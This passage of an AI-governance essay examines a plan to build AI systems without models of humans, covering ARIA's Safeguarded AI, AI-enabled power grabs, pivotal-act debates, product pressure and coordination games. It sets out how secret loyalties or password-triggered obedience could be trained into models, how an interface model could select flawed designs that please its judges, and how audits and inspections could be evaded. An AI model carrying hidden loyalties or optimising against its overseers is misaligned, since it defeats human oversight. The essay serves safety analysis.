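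Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she argues that as AI agents produce more proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to be able to audit these carefully. ARIA is funding tools that would help people put into words what they want, as well as knowledge that no single person holds. The tools would also show them counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This would help operators of a restricted system with the steps they would find hardest.

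A project on the supply of medicines indicates how much work it takes to state the goals in a field that involves many people. The team interviewed more than 80 industry professionals, in addition to building mathematical models of supply chains. A system that does not model humans could not have conducted the interviews or worked out from the answers what mattered.

The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites proposals, on a rolling basis, for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. An earlier American programme gives some grounds for optimism, because its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

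ARIA says the programme moved to cybersecurity because AI is progressing quickly and the threat is urgent. The move also favours problems with shorter specifications. It is easier to define which messages a firewall must block than to define a good supply of medicines. The programme relies on general AI agents, which model humans, so it does not test the deferral plan. It aims to let people check the agents' work so that they do not have to trust the agents blindly.

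Ammann acknowledges that people will still have to make some decisions even with better tools, since specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences. For example, engineers might prove that a power grid will fail less than once in ten years, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough. Part of the programme supports research on how the people affected could make those choices together.

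## Deciding who directs the system in the meantime

The deferral plan postpones teaching human values to a machine, but from the first day the machine's operators still have to make value choices by choosing its tasks and deciding what to do with the results.

Suppose the operators ask a system that does not model humans for a faster way to factor large numbers, and it finds one. The task is pure mathematics, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying. But much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on factoring being slow. If the operators publish the method, criminals can use it before the banks have replaced their software. If they keep it secret, they can read many other people's messages. They could warn the banks first, but they would have to decide which banks, in which countries, and how long to wait before publishing. Each option benefits some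 people at the expense of others, and the system cannot help with the decision.

Kumar and Garrabrant saw this difficulty in *Thoughts on Human Models* and linked it to what Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, calls the *human safety problem*.

### The human safety problem

A machine-learning system can work well on inputs like those it trained on but fail badly on unfamiliar ones. In December 2018, Dai argued that people probably have the same weakness. They may behave sensibly only within a small range of situations, and advanced AI could quickly take them outside it.

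An obedient AI system might give its users so much power so fast that their moral development could not keep up. It might also invent irresistible addictions, or persuade users with mistaken moral arguments. Other people could use their own AI systems to manipulate users deliberately. Dai expected the manipulators to have the advantage, because it is easy to measure whether a target has adopted a new belief but hard to define how manipulation differs from useful information.

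The restriction on human models removes some of these dangers from the developer's own system, which would be bad at designing addictions or writing persuasive arguments. But it doesn't address the danger of sudden power, because a team whose system had just designed a working nanofactory would hold a power nobody has held before and have no practice using it.

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly about unfamiliar cases and notice when they are out of their depth. Dai replied that explicit reasoning often goes wrong too, and that Nazism and cults may be examples of people exploiting such errors in others. Another participant trusted instinct more than reflection. He said that someone whose grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people should listen to the gut feeling that this is wrong. Dai answered that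 instincts also come from narrow experience, so they offer little guidance on whether it is acceptable to switch off a computer game in which sentient creatures have evolved. He later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other.

An organisation can add a similar check by requiring several people to agree before it releases anything irreversible. At least one should be able to follow the technical argument, and at least one should be willing to call its conclusion monstrous. The restricted phase needs few operators, so a developer could select and train them carefully, which is impossible with the millions of people who use a chatbot.

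### A system that cannot refuse

People can refuse orders, as they did in August 1991, when a coup by Soviet officials against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament. A system that does not model humans offers no such protection, because it cannot represent how an order would affect people.

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals demonstrated the problem in 2022 with software for designing drugs. The software normally avoided molecules that it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers made it select for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The software could score molecules, but it could not detect that it was now being used to design poisons instead of medicines.

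A developer could still block some orders by describing the forbidden products physically. Knowledge of anatomy does not count as a human model here, so the system could identify molecules that stop people breathing and reject requests for them. However, the operators who write such rules can delete them, and the rules do not work when the harm depends on who uses a product and why. A drone that finds mobile phones under earthquake rubble can also find the phones of people hiding from the police. To distinguish these uses, a system would need to model authority, consent and fear.

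How much protection the restriction removes depends on who gives the harmful order. A general language model's refusals provide little protection against its developer's leaders, because anyone who controls the model's training can usually train them away. Refusals provide more protection against an engineer or official who can give the model orders but cannot retrain it. A restricted system would carry out that person's harmful order unless someone else reviewed it first.

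In a 2025 article on law-following AI, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They worried that governments could otherwise replace reluctant officials with obedient "AI henchmen". This safeguard isn't available during the restricted phase, because deciding whether an act is fraud or intimidation requires a good understanding of people. The institution that runs the system therefore has to provide the safeguards against misuse.

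### How a small group could seize power

In an April 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, but AI could make many of these people unnecessary.

The report describes three mechanisms. The leaders of a company or state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into systems that many other people use, including the armed forces. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. The group might then stage a military coup, build weapons of its own, or gradually dismantle the checks on an elected leader. Competition could speed this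 up. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that markets may concentrate power in a few hands before governments can react.

Leaving out human models would make some of this harder. A restricted system could not write propaganda or advise a coup plotter on which generals to approach. It would also have difficulty secretly serving anyone's interests, because it could not work out what those interests were. However, it could still obey whoever supplied a hidden password.

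Exclusive access is a separate concern because the deferral plan deliberately gives a small group the strongest technical system. If the system completes a decisive task, that group may gain a capability nobody else can match. The group could also use an ordinary language model to plan its political strategy and the restricted system to design weapons.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers publish rules against using AI to seize power, inspect models and training data for secret loyalties, and protect the models from theft and tampering. Developers should also disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. Governments should avoid merging AI development into a single project unless they have to. They should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure nobody controls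 enough of it to carry out a coup.

Giving more groups access could put the system in the hands of malicious people. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) discusses a "bad principal problem", in which malicious people have powerful AI that is aligned with them. Its remedies include preventing such people from developing very capable systems. For reckless developers, it also recommends strong security around a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) so that nobody can steal and deploy the model.

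A developer can reduce the conflict by sharing control of one system instead of handing out copies. Suppose ten people can each use a system alone, and each has a 2 per cent chance of trying to misuse it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 18 per cent. If every task needs two signatures, misuse requires two willing people, and the chance that at least two of the ten are willing in the same year is about 1.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, so the second signature protects much less if the director appoints everyone who can give it.

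### Critch's case against acting alone

Some supporters of decisive tasks want the first developer of safe AGI to shut down every rival project by force. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued against this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held this view. The methods he objected to included hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, media campaigns written by AI, and threats.

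Critch mainly argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other organisations would stop trusting a laboratory that intended to attack them. Rivals would fear for their property and even safety, so they would hurry to build AGI first and take more risks. Inside the laboratory, a sense of being at war with the world would be hard to maintain as the staff grew, and colleagues would begin to suspect each other. Once the team had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before somebody could intervene.

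Recruitment would make this worse, because the laboratory would need people willing to violate property rights and national borders for the greater good. Critch said their chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the company.

He agreed that a rival project would probably cause human extinction if the world let it continue, but he denied that the first successful team had to be the one to stop it. Well before AGI, a company could show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He even supported developing electromagnetic pulse devices that could disable computers in an emergency, but he thought AGI developers were the wrong people to plan this.

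Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described an alternative, which he called a *distributed process*. His example was an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everybody, it would be the kind of act he opposed. But one company could design the emitters, another could build them, and several states could install them within their own borders. He considered this approach safer because the change would happen piece by piece, and easier because nobody would appear to be taking over the world, but he did not predict that it would succeed.

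Critch's objections apply most directly to tasks that coerce rivals, and much less to tasks like brain scanning. But rivals of a secretive molecular manufacturing project cannot know what its owners intend, so they might fear coercion anyway.

One reader of the first essay suggested that plans trade off technical ability against political ability. Unlimited ability of either kind would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic plan needs some of both. The deferral plan gives up whatever political help an AI system could provide, so its operators would need allies more than other developers do. This makes Critch's warning about losing allies especially relevant.

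### What his critics answered

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments. He pointed out that the world had not banned research that makes pathogens more dangerous, despite having alarming examples and ideas for regulating it. He expected AI to be harder to regulate because its central dangers are less visible and it involves far more money. An American executive order of May 2025 paused federal funding for some of that pathogen research, but this falls far short of a worldwide ban.

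In the discussion of *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing the two strategies' chances of preventing extinction. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for other people's reactions. Another reader objected that the team would then have to defeat the world's armies and govern, and that building an AI system to do this safely seemed hardly easier than fully solving alignment.

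Yudkowsky replied to the second essay that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. If the answer involved drones, he wanted to know who controlled them. He said he talked about burning all GPUs to admit frankly that any such plan is scary.

A commenter who designed secure hardware and software unintentionally gave him some support. The commenter thought engineers could protect the monitoring system against most attacks, but doubted that anybody could define what a rogue AI looks like from the outside. A false alarm might then lead to an attack on a computer in another country.

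These questions about Critch's example are harder for a single laboratory to answer than for several states that each control the emitters on their own territory and can at least refuse to fire them.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI mostly defended the freedom to discuss unilateral acts. He welcomed work on distributed processes but gave them only a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being what saves the future. One of Critch's supporters gave almost the same estimate for unilateral acts. Bensinger worried that extra participants would make a plan's flaws harder to see and slow down the most careful developers, who would already be slower than their competitors. He also distinguished an action that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by one. For example, when American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they avoided some harm from bad tests, but far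 more harm followed from the lack of testing.

In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one of Critch's sympathisers answered part of this by describing forces that might make AI safer without any dramatic event. For example, developers may work harder on alignment because aligned systems perform better. The sympathiser didn't claim this would be enough. The essay's author replied that many helpful-sounding plans, even taken together, would not end the period of danger.

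Another defender thought the developers' initial intentions would hardly matter. A team with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the system would talk them out of a bad plan. A system that does not model humans could not give such advice, so its operators would probably do whatever they had intended before they built it.

### Three possible arrangements

Directing the system consists of four functions: writing specifications, vetoing tasks and releases, auditing the work, and settling disputes. The table shows how a developer, a national government and an international body would probably handle them.

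| | One developer | A national government | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes specifications | Its own engineers | Officials, or contractors under their orders | Technical staff from member states |
| Can veto | The board or a safety committee | The head of government, sometimes a court or legislature | Member states, under the treaty's voting rules |
| Audits | Outsiders whom the developer admits | Official inspectors and legislative committees, often in secret | Inspectors from several countries |
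| In a dispute | Managers, staff and investors bargain, and a court may decide later | The chain of command prevails until a court or legislature intervenes | Work stops, or a member leaves and continues alone |

A single developer has the engineers who best understand the specifications, and it can act quickly. However, a veto over its decisions may be hard to enforce. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

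In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee could halt the release of its models. This power would not be enough for the deferral plan, because a developer might use a model internally to complete a decisive task without ever releasing it.

Auditors can compensate for some of this. In a comment on *Principles for the AGI Race*, a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong recommended that an organisation choose a small group of trusted people to examine its actions very closely, in a way that a wider audience can follow. Under the deferral plan, these people would need to read every specification and see a complete record of tasks, including rejected ones. Their independence is doubtful if the developer can replace them.

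A government has courts, elections and a recognised right to use force. It could use these to oversee the system from outside, through what *Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls a licensing regime, in which regulators can block a deployment that carries more risk than society accepts. If the government directs the system itself, the same officials give the orders and judge whether they are acceptable. Military secrecy would leave even fewer people able to object. This is close to the situation that Davidson and colleagues fear most, and foreign governments would have no say in it.

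An international body would give them one, but it might be very slow. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control nuclear technology, with no country able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would not accept this, and the plan failed. In August 2002 an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites, but the United Nations Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. That delay was more than twice the longest period Yudkowsky allowed for a decisive task.

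Vetoes also block good decisions. If each of five governments independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial task, the chance that at least one of them rejects it is 41 per cent. The operators could lower this chance by requiring only three of the five to approve a task, but the majority would then sometimes overrule the only government that has noticed a danger.

None of the three bodies has to perform all four functions. A developer's engineers could write the specifications, a national regulator could hold the veto, and inspectors from rival countries, who would have the strongest reason to look for abuse, could audit the work. Splitting the functions this way seems better than giving all four to any one body in the table, provided that work stops automatically during a dispute. Otherwise the operators could finish the task before the dispute was resolved.

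The first signs of trouble would probably appear in the paperwork. Reviewers might go months without rejecting anything, "urgent" tasks might skip the second signature, or the regulator might learn of a task only after the system had completed it. The regulator would have to act on these signs early, because operators who had completed a decisive task might be powerful enough to ignore the regulator.

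## Resisting pressure from users and customers

The restriction on human models can fail even if every operator is honest. Users will ask for improvements. Most requests will be reasonable, but a developer who grants them one at a time could end up with a system that understands people well. The operators are users themselves. Paying customers would probably use the system too, because the restricted phase might last for years and the computers are expensive.

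Suppose the system designs metal alloys. At first its only users are metallurgists, who enter limits on strength, weight, melting point and cost and get back a recipe.

### Five reasonable improvements

A kettle maker with no metallurgist on staff would rather type "something that won't rust or taste of metal" than write a technical specification. A language front end makes this possible, but the system then has to know what people mean by such phrases and what they leave out, such as that the kettle shouldn't poison anyone.

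The kettle maker then asks why the recipe contains so much chromium. An accountant can't use an answer that would satisfy a metallurgist, so the developer adds explanations fitted to the reader. To write them, the system has to estimate what each reader knows and what would confuse them. A system that can predict which explanation a reader will understand is close to being able to predict which one the reader will accept.

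By the third order, the customer is tired of repeating that it buys only from European suppliers and dislikes long reports. With memory, the customer no longer has to repeat this, but the system now has a record of that customer's preferences and corrections.

With thousands of customers, the developer can also collect ratings and train the system on them. This generally makes the answers more helpful, but it rewards the system for knowing what people approve of, which removes the independence that made its designs easy to audit.

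Finally, the customer asks the system to buy the metal, which saves the customer days of correspondence. The system has to write to suppliers, guess which of them is exaggerating a shortage and decide when a reminder will annoy a supplier. These tasks require it to predict how people will react to its own actions, a skill that manipulation also requires.

Training the alloy designer on ratings may do the most damage because it changes the designer itself, whereas the developer could put the front end, the explanations and the memory in a separate program.

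### Two coding tools and a theorem prover

Products released since 2024 have followed parts of this path. Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers, who soon began using it for "almost everything else", according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). Boris Cherny, an engineer at the company, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that these uses included planning holidays, cleaning up email, cancelling subscriptions and controlling an oven.

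In January 2026 Anthropic responded with Cowork, a version for people who do not program, built on the same foundations. At first only subscribers paying at least $100 a month could use it. Within a month Anthropic had extended it to cheaper plans and to companies, and users could store their preferred tone and a description of their job. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he had long considered Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool, because it can do almost anything by running commands on a computer.

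OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, changed in much the same way. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) describes an April update that let it operate other programs on the user's computer and schedule its own future work. A memory feature, released in preview, stored personal preferences and corrections. Teams were already using Codex to keep up with conversations in Slack and Gmail, and it could now point out which comments in a shared document needed the user's attention.

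Both tools ran from the start on general language models, which already modeled humans, so neither tool acquired its human models this way. Their histories are good evidence of what users ask for once a technical product is capable enough, but they do not show how quickly user pressure would lead developers to add human models to a system built without them.

Harmonic, a start-up that began with formal mathematics, is a closer match. It built Aristotle, which later found the trivial proof of Erdős's Problem 124. Harmonic announced a natural-language interface in *One month in*, a month after introducing Aristotle. The announcement came around July 2024, when Daily Nous' *New AI Venture Focuses on Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) described the interface as recent.

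Harmonic gave two reasons for automatic translation between English and Lean. It would let mathematicians and teachers who did not know Lean work with Aristotle, and it would turn textbooks, research papers and blog posts into training data. A developer following the deferral plan should worry more about the second use, because a translator that serves customers can also turn human writing into training data for the prover.

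A year later Harmonic released a test version of a phone app that solves problems users photograph, according to The Decoder. The company has since expanded Aristotle to new subjects for proof, checking software and chip designs. The language front end is the only one of the five improvements that it clearly adopted.

### Where the demand is

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that more than 5 million people were using Codex each week by June 2026, over six times as many as in February. About 20 per cent were knowledge workers, who mainly wanted reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. This group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. According to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets*, a little over 5 per cent of users had personal purposes, such as hobbies and household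 finances, and this group was growing even faster.

Gaps in growth like these can quickly change who a product is for. If programmers start at 75 per cent of users and their number grows by 10 per cent a month, while knowledge workers start at 20 per cent and their number grows by 30 per cent, knowledge workers will outnumber programmers in about eight months. After that, most requests for improvements would come from people who have never written a formal specification and do not want to.

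OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual users who were not developers rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, but it does not give the starting number, which may have been tiny. It also estimates that 25.6 per cent of individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model made those estimates from a random sample of 0.1 per cent of users. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the sample included only people who had allowed OpenAI to train on their queries.

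All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product, and they measure use. Neither announcement reports revenue, so knowledge workers may bring OpenAI more or less money than programmers do. The reported direction of growth is probably right, since Anthropic noticed the same trend among its own users.

### Technical systems that stayed narrow

Some successful systems have not turned into assistants. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, extended protein prediction to DNA, RNA and small molecules. This required more knowledge of chemistry but not of the biologists who use it. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model predicts later states of the atmosphere from its present state, and human forecasters decide whether to issue warnings.

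The users of both systems are specialists who already describe their problems in a standard format, such as a protein sequence or a grid of temperatures, so they would gain little from a language interface. They can also compare the predictions with measurements, which are a better training signal than ratings. Neither system depends on subscriptions from the general public.

Similarly, verification companies stay narrow because their customers are paying for a proof. Lanyon AI (2026), a start-up in Princeton, announced in August that it would first serve industries such as aerospace and nuclear energy, where a mostly right answer is not good enough. It had raised $10.6 million. Harmonic raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Those sums measure investors'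 hopes, but they suggest that a developer can finance a narrow product.

A narrow product can still contain a lot of knowledge about people. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said that Aristotle took four hours to recreate part of the laboratory's reactor control software from a single paper and 254 words of instructions. This requires a good grasp of English. Lanyon's product also includes a language model. Lanyon and the company that makes Aristotle have both kept to verification, but they still needed systems that can interpret human language.

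### Gwern's argument and Drexler's

An older debate covers the pressure on narrow systems. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays good routes but does not drive the car. Such a system is a *tool*, whereas an *agent* also carries out the action it has chosen.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues partly on economic grounds that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs. Customers want to be at their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. People also slow the work down, and the delay matters more as machines improve. If a machine takes nine hours to design an alloy and a person takes one hour to approve it, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better machine takes only one minute, removing the person makes the job 61 times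 faster.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to try next. The original AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it began playing against itself.

His example from YouTube shows how this can involve people. The company replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. A researcher on the project said in 2019 that this had produced YouTube's largest single-launch improvement in two years, because the system could "lead the users toward a different state".

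But agents do not have to model people. The controller that ran a fusion reactor's magnets acted on the world without modeling anyone, and self-play made AlphaGo less dependent on human data. The argument about learning is therefore compatible with the plan to postpone value alignment. The economic argument does threaten the plan, because many of the jobs that customers want done from start to finish involve other people.

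In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the opposite view of where demand would lead. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task. No single service needs every ability, and if some services build new ones, the collection could eventually do everything a general agent could. He therefore thought customers had little practical reason to want a single self-modifying agent with goals of its own. Separate services would also be easier to test and could check one another's work.

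Drexler also suggested that people could avoid delaying basic AI research by setting a project's objectives and monitoring its use of resources, without approving every step. But he expected that products acting directly on the human world would often need extensive human involvement, and those are the products in which customers would most like to save time.

Events since 2019 mostly support Gwern's view of what customers buy. The two leading coding tools became general agents, and by spring 2026 OpenAI's lawyers, accountants and recruiters were all using Codex as their main AI tool, whereas Drexler's account would suggest a separate service for each profession. OpenAI has obvious reasons to use its own product, so its staff are a poor guide to other companies. Drexler's view has support from protein prediction, weather forecasting and verification. Today's agents also mostly carry out tasks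 people set for them, which fits his description of agents as one kind of service.

Even if Drexler had been entirely right, it would not help the deferral plan much, because his AI services are narrow in what they do but still model people. He assumed that they would have a strong command of natural language, and he wanted them to include models that predict what people approve of, trained on news, fiction, law and philosophy.

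### Separating the interface from the solver

A developer could let customers make requests in natural language without training the alloy-design system on language. An interface model would talk with the customer and turn the request into a formal problem. The alloy-design system, which has no human models, would receive only that problem and return a recipe, which the interface model would explain to the customer.

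Lanyon's design is similar. Its language model writes a specification, and symbolic methods expand this into code and a proof together. The company claims that the code is guaranteed to match the specification, although the specification may be wrong.

The developer has only moved the human model to another part of the system, so the product as a whole still contains one, and the interface can mislead customers who learn about an alloy only through it. The separation still helps if the solver cannot tailor its recipes to the people who judge them and those people test the metal itself.

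The gain disappears if the interface model chooses between recipes. Suppose one recipe in a hundred meets the specification but has a hidden flaw and looks better to customers than any sound recipe. If the solver produces a single recipe, the customer has a 1 per cent chance of getting a flawed one. If it produces 300 and the interface model picks the one customers will like best, the chance is about 95 per cent. Together, the two parts behave like a system that optimises against its judges, although the solver still does not model them. The interface model should therefore translate requests and leave the choice to a fixed technical criterion or a metallurgist.

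Information can also leak back to the solver. If it offers eight recipes and is told which one the customer bought, it receives up to three bits of information about the customer. That is harmless if every job starts with a fresh copy of the solver, but a developer who trains the solver on a million such choices is in effect training it on customer ratings.

Engineers can check the separation by occasionally giving the solver problems written by a person. If it does noticeably worse on these than on equivalent problems from the interface model, it has probably come to rely on hints about the customer.

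### Fixed formats, change control and audits

The separation depends on a narrow channel between the two parts. The developer can set a fixed input format that allows only quantities, units and equations, and have a simple program reject everything else.

A formal language alone is not narrow enough, because its files can still contain ordinary English. In an example Harmonic published, Aristotle received a Lean file about an olympiad problem. A comment in the file, which Lean ignores, gave the problem and a complete proof in English, and Aristotle followed that proof step by step to produce the formal one. A "notes" field could create the same gap in an alloy designer's input format. If customers write more in that field every month, the format is failing to keep the input narrow.

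The developer needs another score to replace ratings. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in *Thoughts on Human Models* that some methods built around human feedback might still work with purely algorithmic feedback, such as from a simulator or a laboratory test of the metal. Human ratings are a weak signal for difficult work anyway. Gwern notes that the raters for GPT-3 and GPT-4 easily fell for fluent but wrong text.

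The score should also depend on how good the advice is, not on whether customers accept it, a distinction Drexler drew. Suppose one recipe would save a factory ten hours a week but only 30 per cent of customers would adopt it, while another would save six hours and 80 per cent would adopt it. Rewarding the system for the hours it actually saves favours the second recipe, which saves an average of 4.8 hours per customer against 3, and encourages the system to learn persuasion. The first recipe scores higher if the reward is based on the hours a recipe would save *if adopted*. Adoption rates that rise while the laboratory results stay the same would be an early sign that the system has learned to persuade customers.

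Written change control means listing everything the solver may receive, store and train on, and testing the solver again for human models before anyone changes the list. The test should compare each new version with the original rather than with the previous one. Suppose testers ask the solver which of four flaws an inspector would miss, and raise an alarm only if a change adds more than two percentage points to its score. Ten changes could then take the score from 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 45 per cent without an alarm. If a growing share of changes skip the test because someone has classed them as "interface only", that is a sign that the procedure is failing.

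Customers should not be able to retrain the solver themselves. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that somebody might turn even an AI designed to have no information about the world into a general agent by training it on real-world data.

Outside auditors can check whether the developer follows its own rules. They need the messages that pass between the interface and the solver, as well as every version of the solver, including unreleased ones. They should also read the advertisements. If the sales team promises a system that "learns how you work" but the list of permitted data includes nothing about how users work, either the promise or the list is wrong. An audit is failing when the developer chooses which version the auditors see, or when the auditors first learn of a new feature from its launch.

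These defences all make the product less convenient, so customers will keep asking the developer to relax them, especially if a rival offers something friendlier. A developer could avoid much of this pressure by selling the alloys and keeping the design system in-house. The kettle maker would then deal with a human salesperson, and only the metallurgists using the system might still ask for a notes field.

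## Keeping the restriction when rival developers do not

A company that turns down its customers' requests may lose those customers to a rival that doesn't. Shah's main doubt about the deferral plan, in his 2019 comment, was about such rivals. He accepted that somebody could probably build AI systems without human models, but he thought the strategy would fail unless everyone waited to build the most useful systems until researchers had solved the problems that human models cause. That could happen in either of the two situations he had described, strong global coordination or a single developer with a large lead.

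A developer with such a lead could complete a decisive task, then keep human models out of its later systems and stop others from adding them. Shah thought that research on systems without human models would contribute little after that point, since the hard part would have been getting a well-meaning developer there first. The research matters most if the system completes the task without human models while rivals are still close behind. Shah therefore suggested that people who wanted to avoid human models should first work out how to create conditions in which developers could do without them.

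### How long a lead lasts

How much of a lead the developer needs depends on the safety tax. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) that the tax changes as AI becomes more capable. Weak systems can do little harm, so making them safe takes little extra effort. He expected the tax to peak around mild or moderate superintelligence, when systems are already dangerous and safety methods are still immature. Better theory and AI help with safety research might then lower it.

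A ban on human models probably does almost no harm to performance in protein prediction or weather forecasting, where human writing would hardly help. It does much more harm in general scientific reasoning, which developers have so far taught mainly with human text. This disadvantage may never shrink, and if Shah is right that the most useful systems are those with the most information about what people want, it grows with capability. A developer would then do best to attempt the decisive task with the least capable system that can manage it, which the capability ceiling also requires.

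If a developer is *L* months ahead, and the restriction slows it to a fraction *s* of its rival's speed, the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A developer with a six-month lead would stay ahead for two years if it worked at three-quarters of its rival's speed, but for only eight months at a quarter of that speed.

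The leading American companies are probably less than six months apart. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that four new versions of Gemini have recently helped Google compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. At present no developer seems to have the lead that Shah's second route requires, so the remaining option is coordination.

### A game between two developers

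Suppose two developers each decide whether to leave models of humans out of their most capable systems. The table shows how good each outcome is for the first developer, and the second faces the same payoffs.

| First developer's choice | Second developer restrains | Second developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Decline | 5, or 3 with monitoring and penalties | 2 |

Without monitoring, each developer does better by declining the restriction, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other keeps the restriction, and 2 instead of 1 if the other also declines. Both therefore decline and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both kept the restriction.

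If monitoring and penalties cut the 5 to 3, a developer that expects the other to restrain does better by restraining as well. Declining is still better if the other declines, so each developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to restrain. If that probability is *p*, restraining earns 1 + 3*p* on average and declining earns 2 + *p*, so restraining is better when *p* is above one half.

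Trust is harder to maintain with more developers. If each of five developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the restriction, the chance that all five keep it is 59 per cent.

The penalty also has to be larger when the chance of detection is lower. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and the penalty is *F*, cheating on a partner who keeps the restriction earns 5 − *dF* on average. With an even chance of detection, a penalty of 4 reduces this to 3. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be 20 for the same effect, which is five times what cooperation is worth to each side.

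Fear of an accident can also help keep developers to the restriction. Suppose that if either developer declines it, there is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Declining while the other restrains is then worth 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from restraining too, so restraint can be stable without inspectors. Each developer would still have to be at least 58 per cent confident that the other will restrain. Persuading rivals that human models are dangerous may therefore help as much as threatening them, but only if they believe their own systems are dangerous too.

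Many agreements hold without a court to enforce them because the parties deal with each other repeatedly. If the original game has more than a one-in-three chance of continuing after each round, a developer does worse by taking 5 once and getting 2 in every later round than by keeping the agreement. Repetition helps little if cheating goes unnoticed, or if the first developer to cheat gains so much power that there are no later rounds.

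### What inspectors would have to find

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, base their proposed agreement on computing power because inspectors can measure it. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban groups of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 500 trillion useful operations a second, the 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

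Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, and few companies can make them. Governments can track sales, watch for unusual electricity use and send inspectors.

A human model leaves no comparable physical trace. A data centre that trains a system on turbine measurements can use the same chips and amount of electricity as one that trains on office email. Inspectors would have to examine the training data, the source of the rewards and any pretrained components. They would also have to make sure that nobody added human models afterwards or used an ordinary language model to choose among the restricted system's designs.

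Adding human models afterwards could take very little computing. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the biology they had filtered out of a model with 6.9 billion parameters by training it on about 300 million tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/800 of the level at which Scher and colleagues' monitoring would begin. The models mostly resisted the retraining, but a developer who cheated could train for hundreds of times longer without reaching that level.

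Developers would also resist such thorough inspection because the data, the reward code and the weights are their most valuable secrets. Even if an honest developer opened everything to inspectors, no available check could prove that the system has no human models. This keeps both *d* and *p* low in the game.

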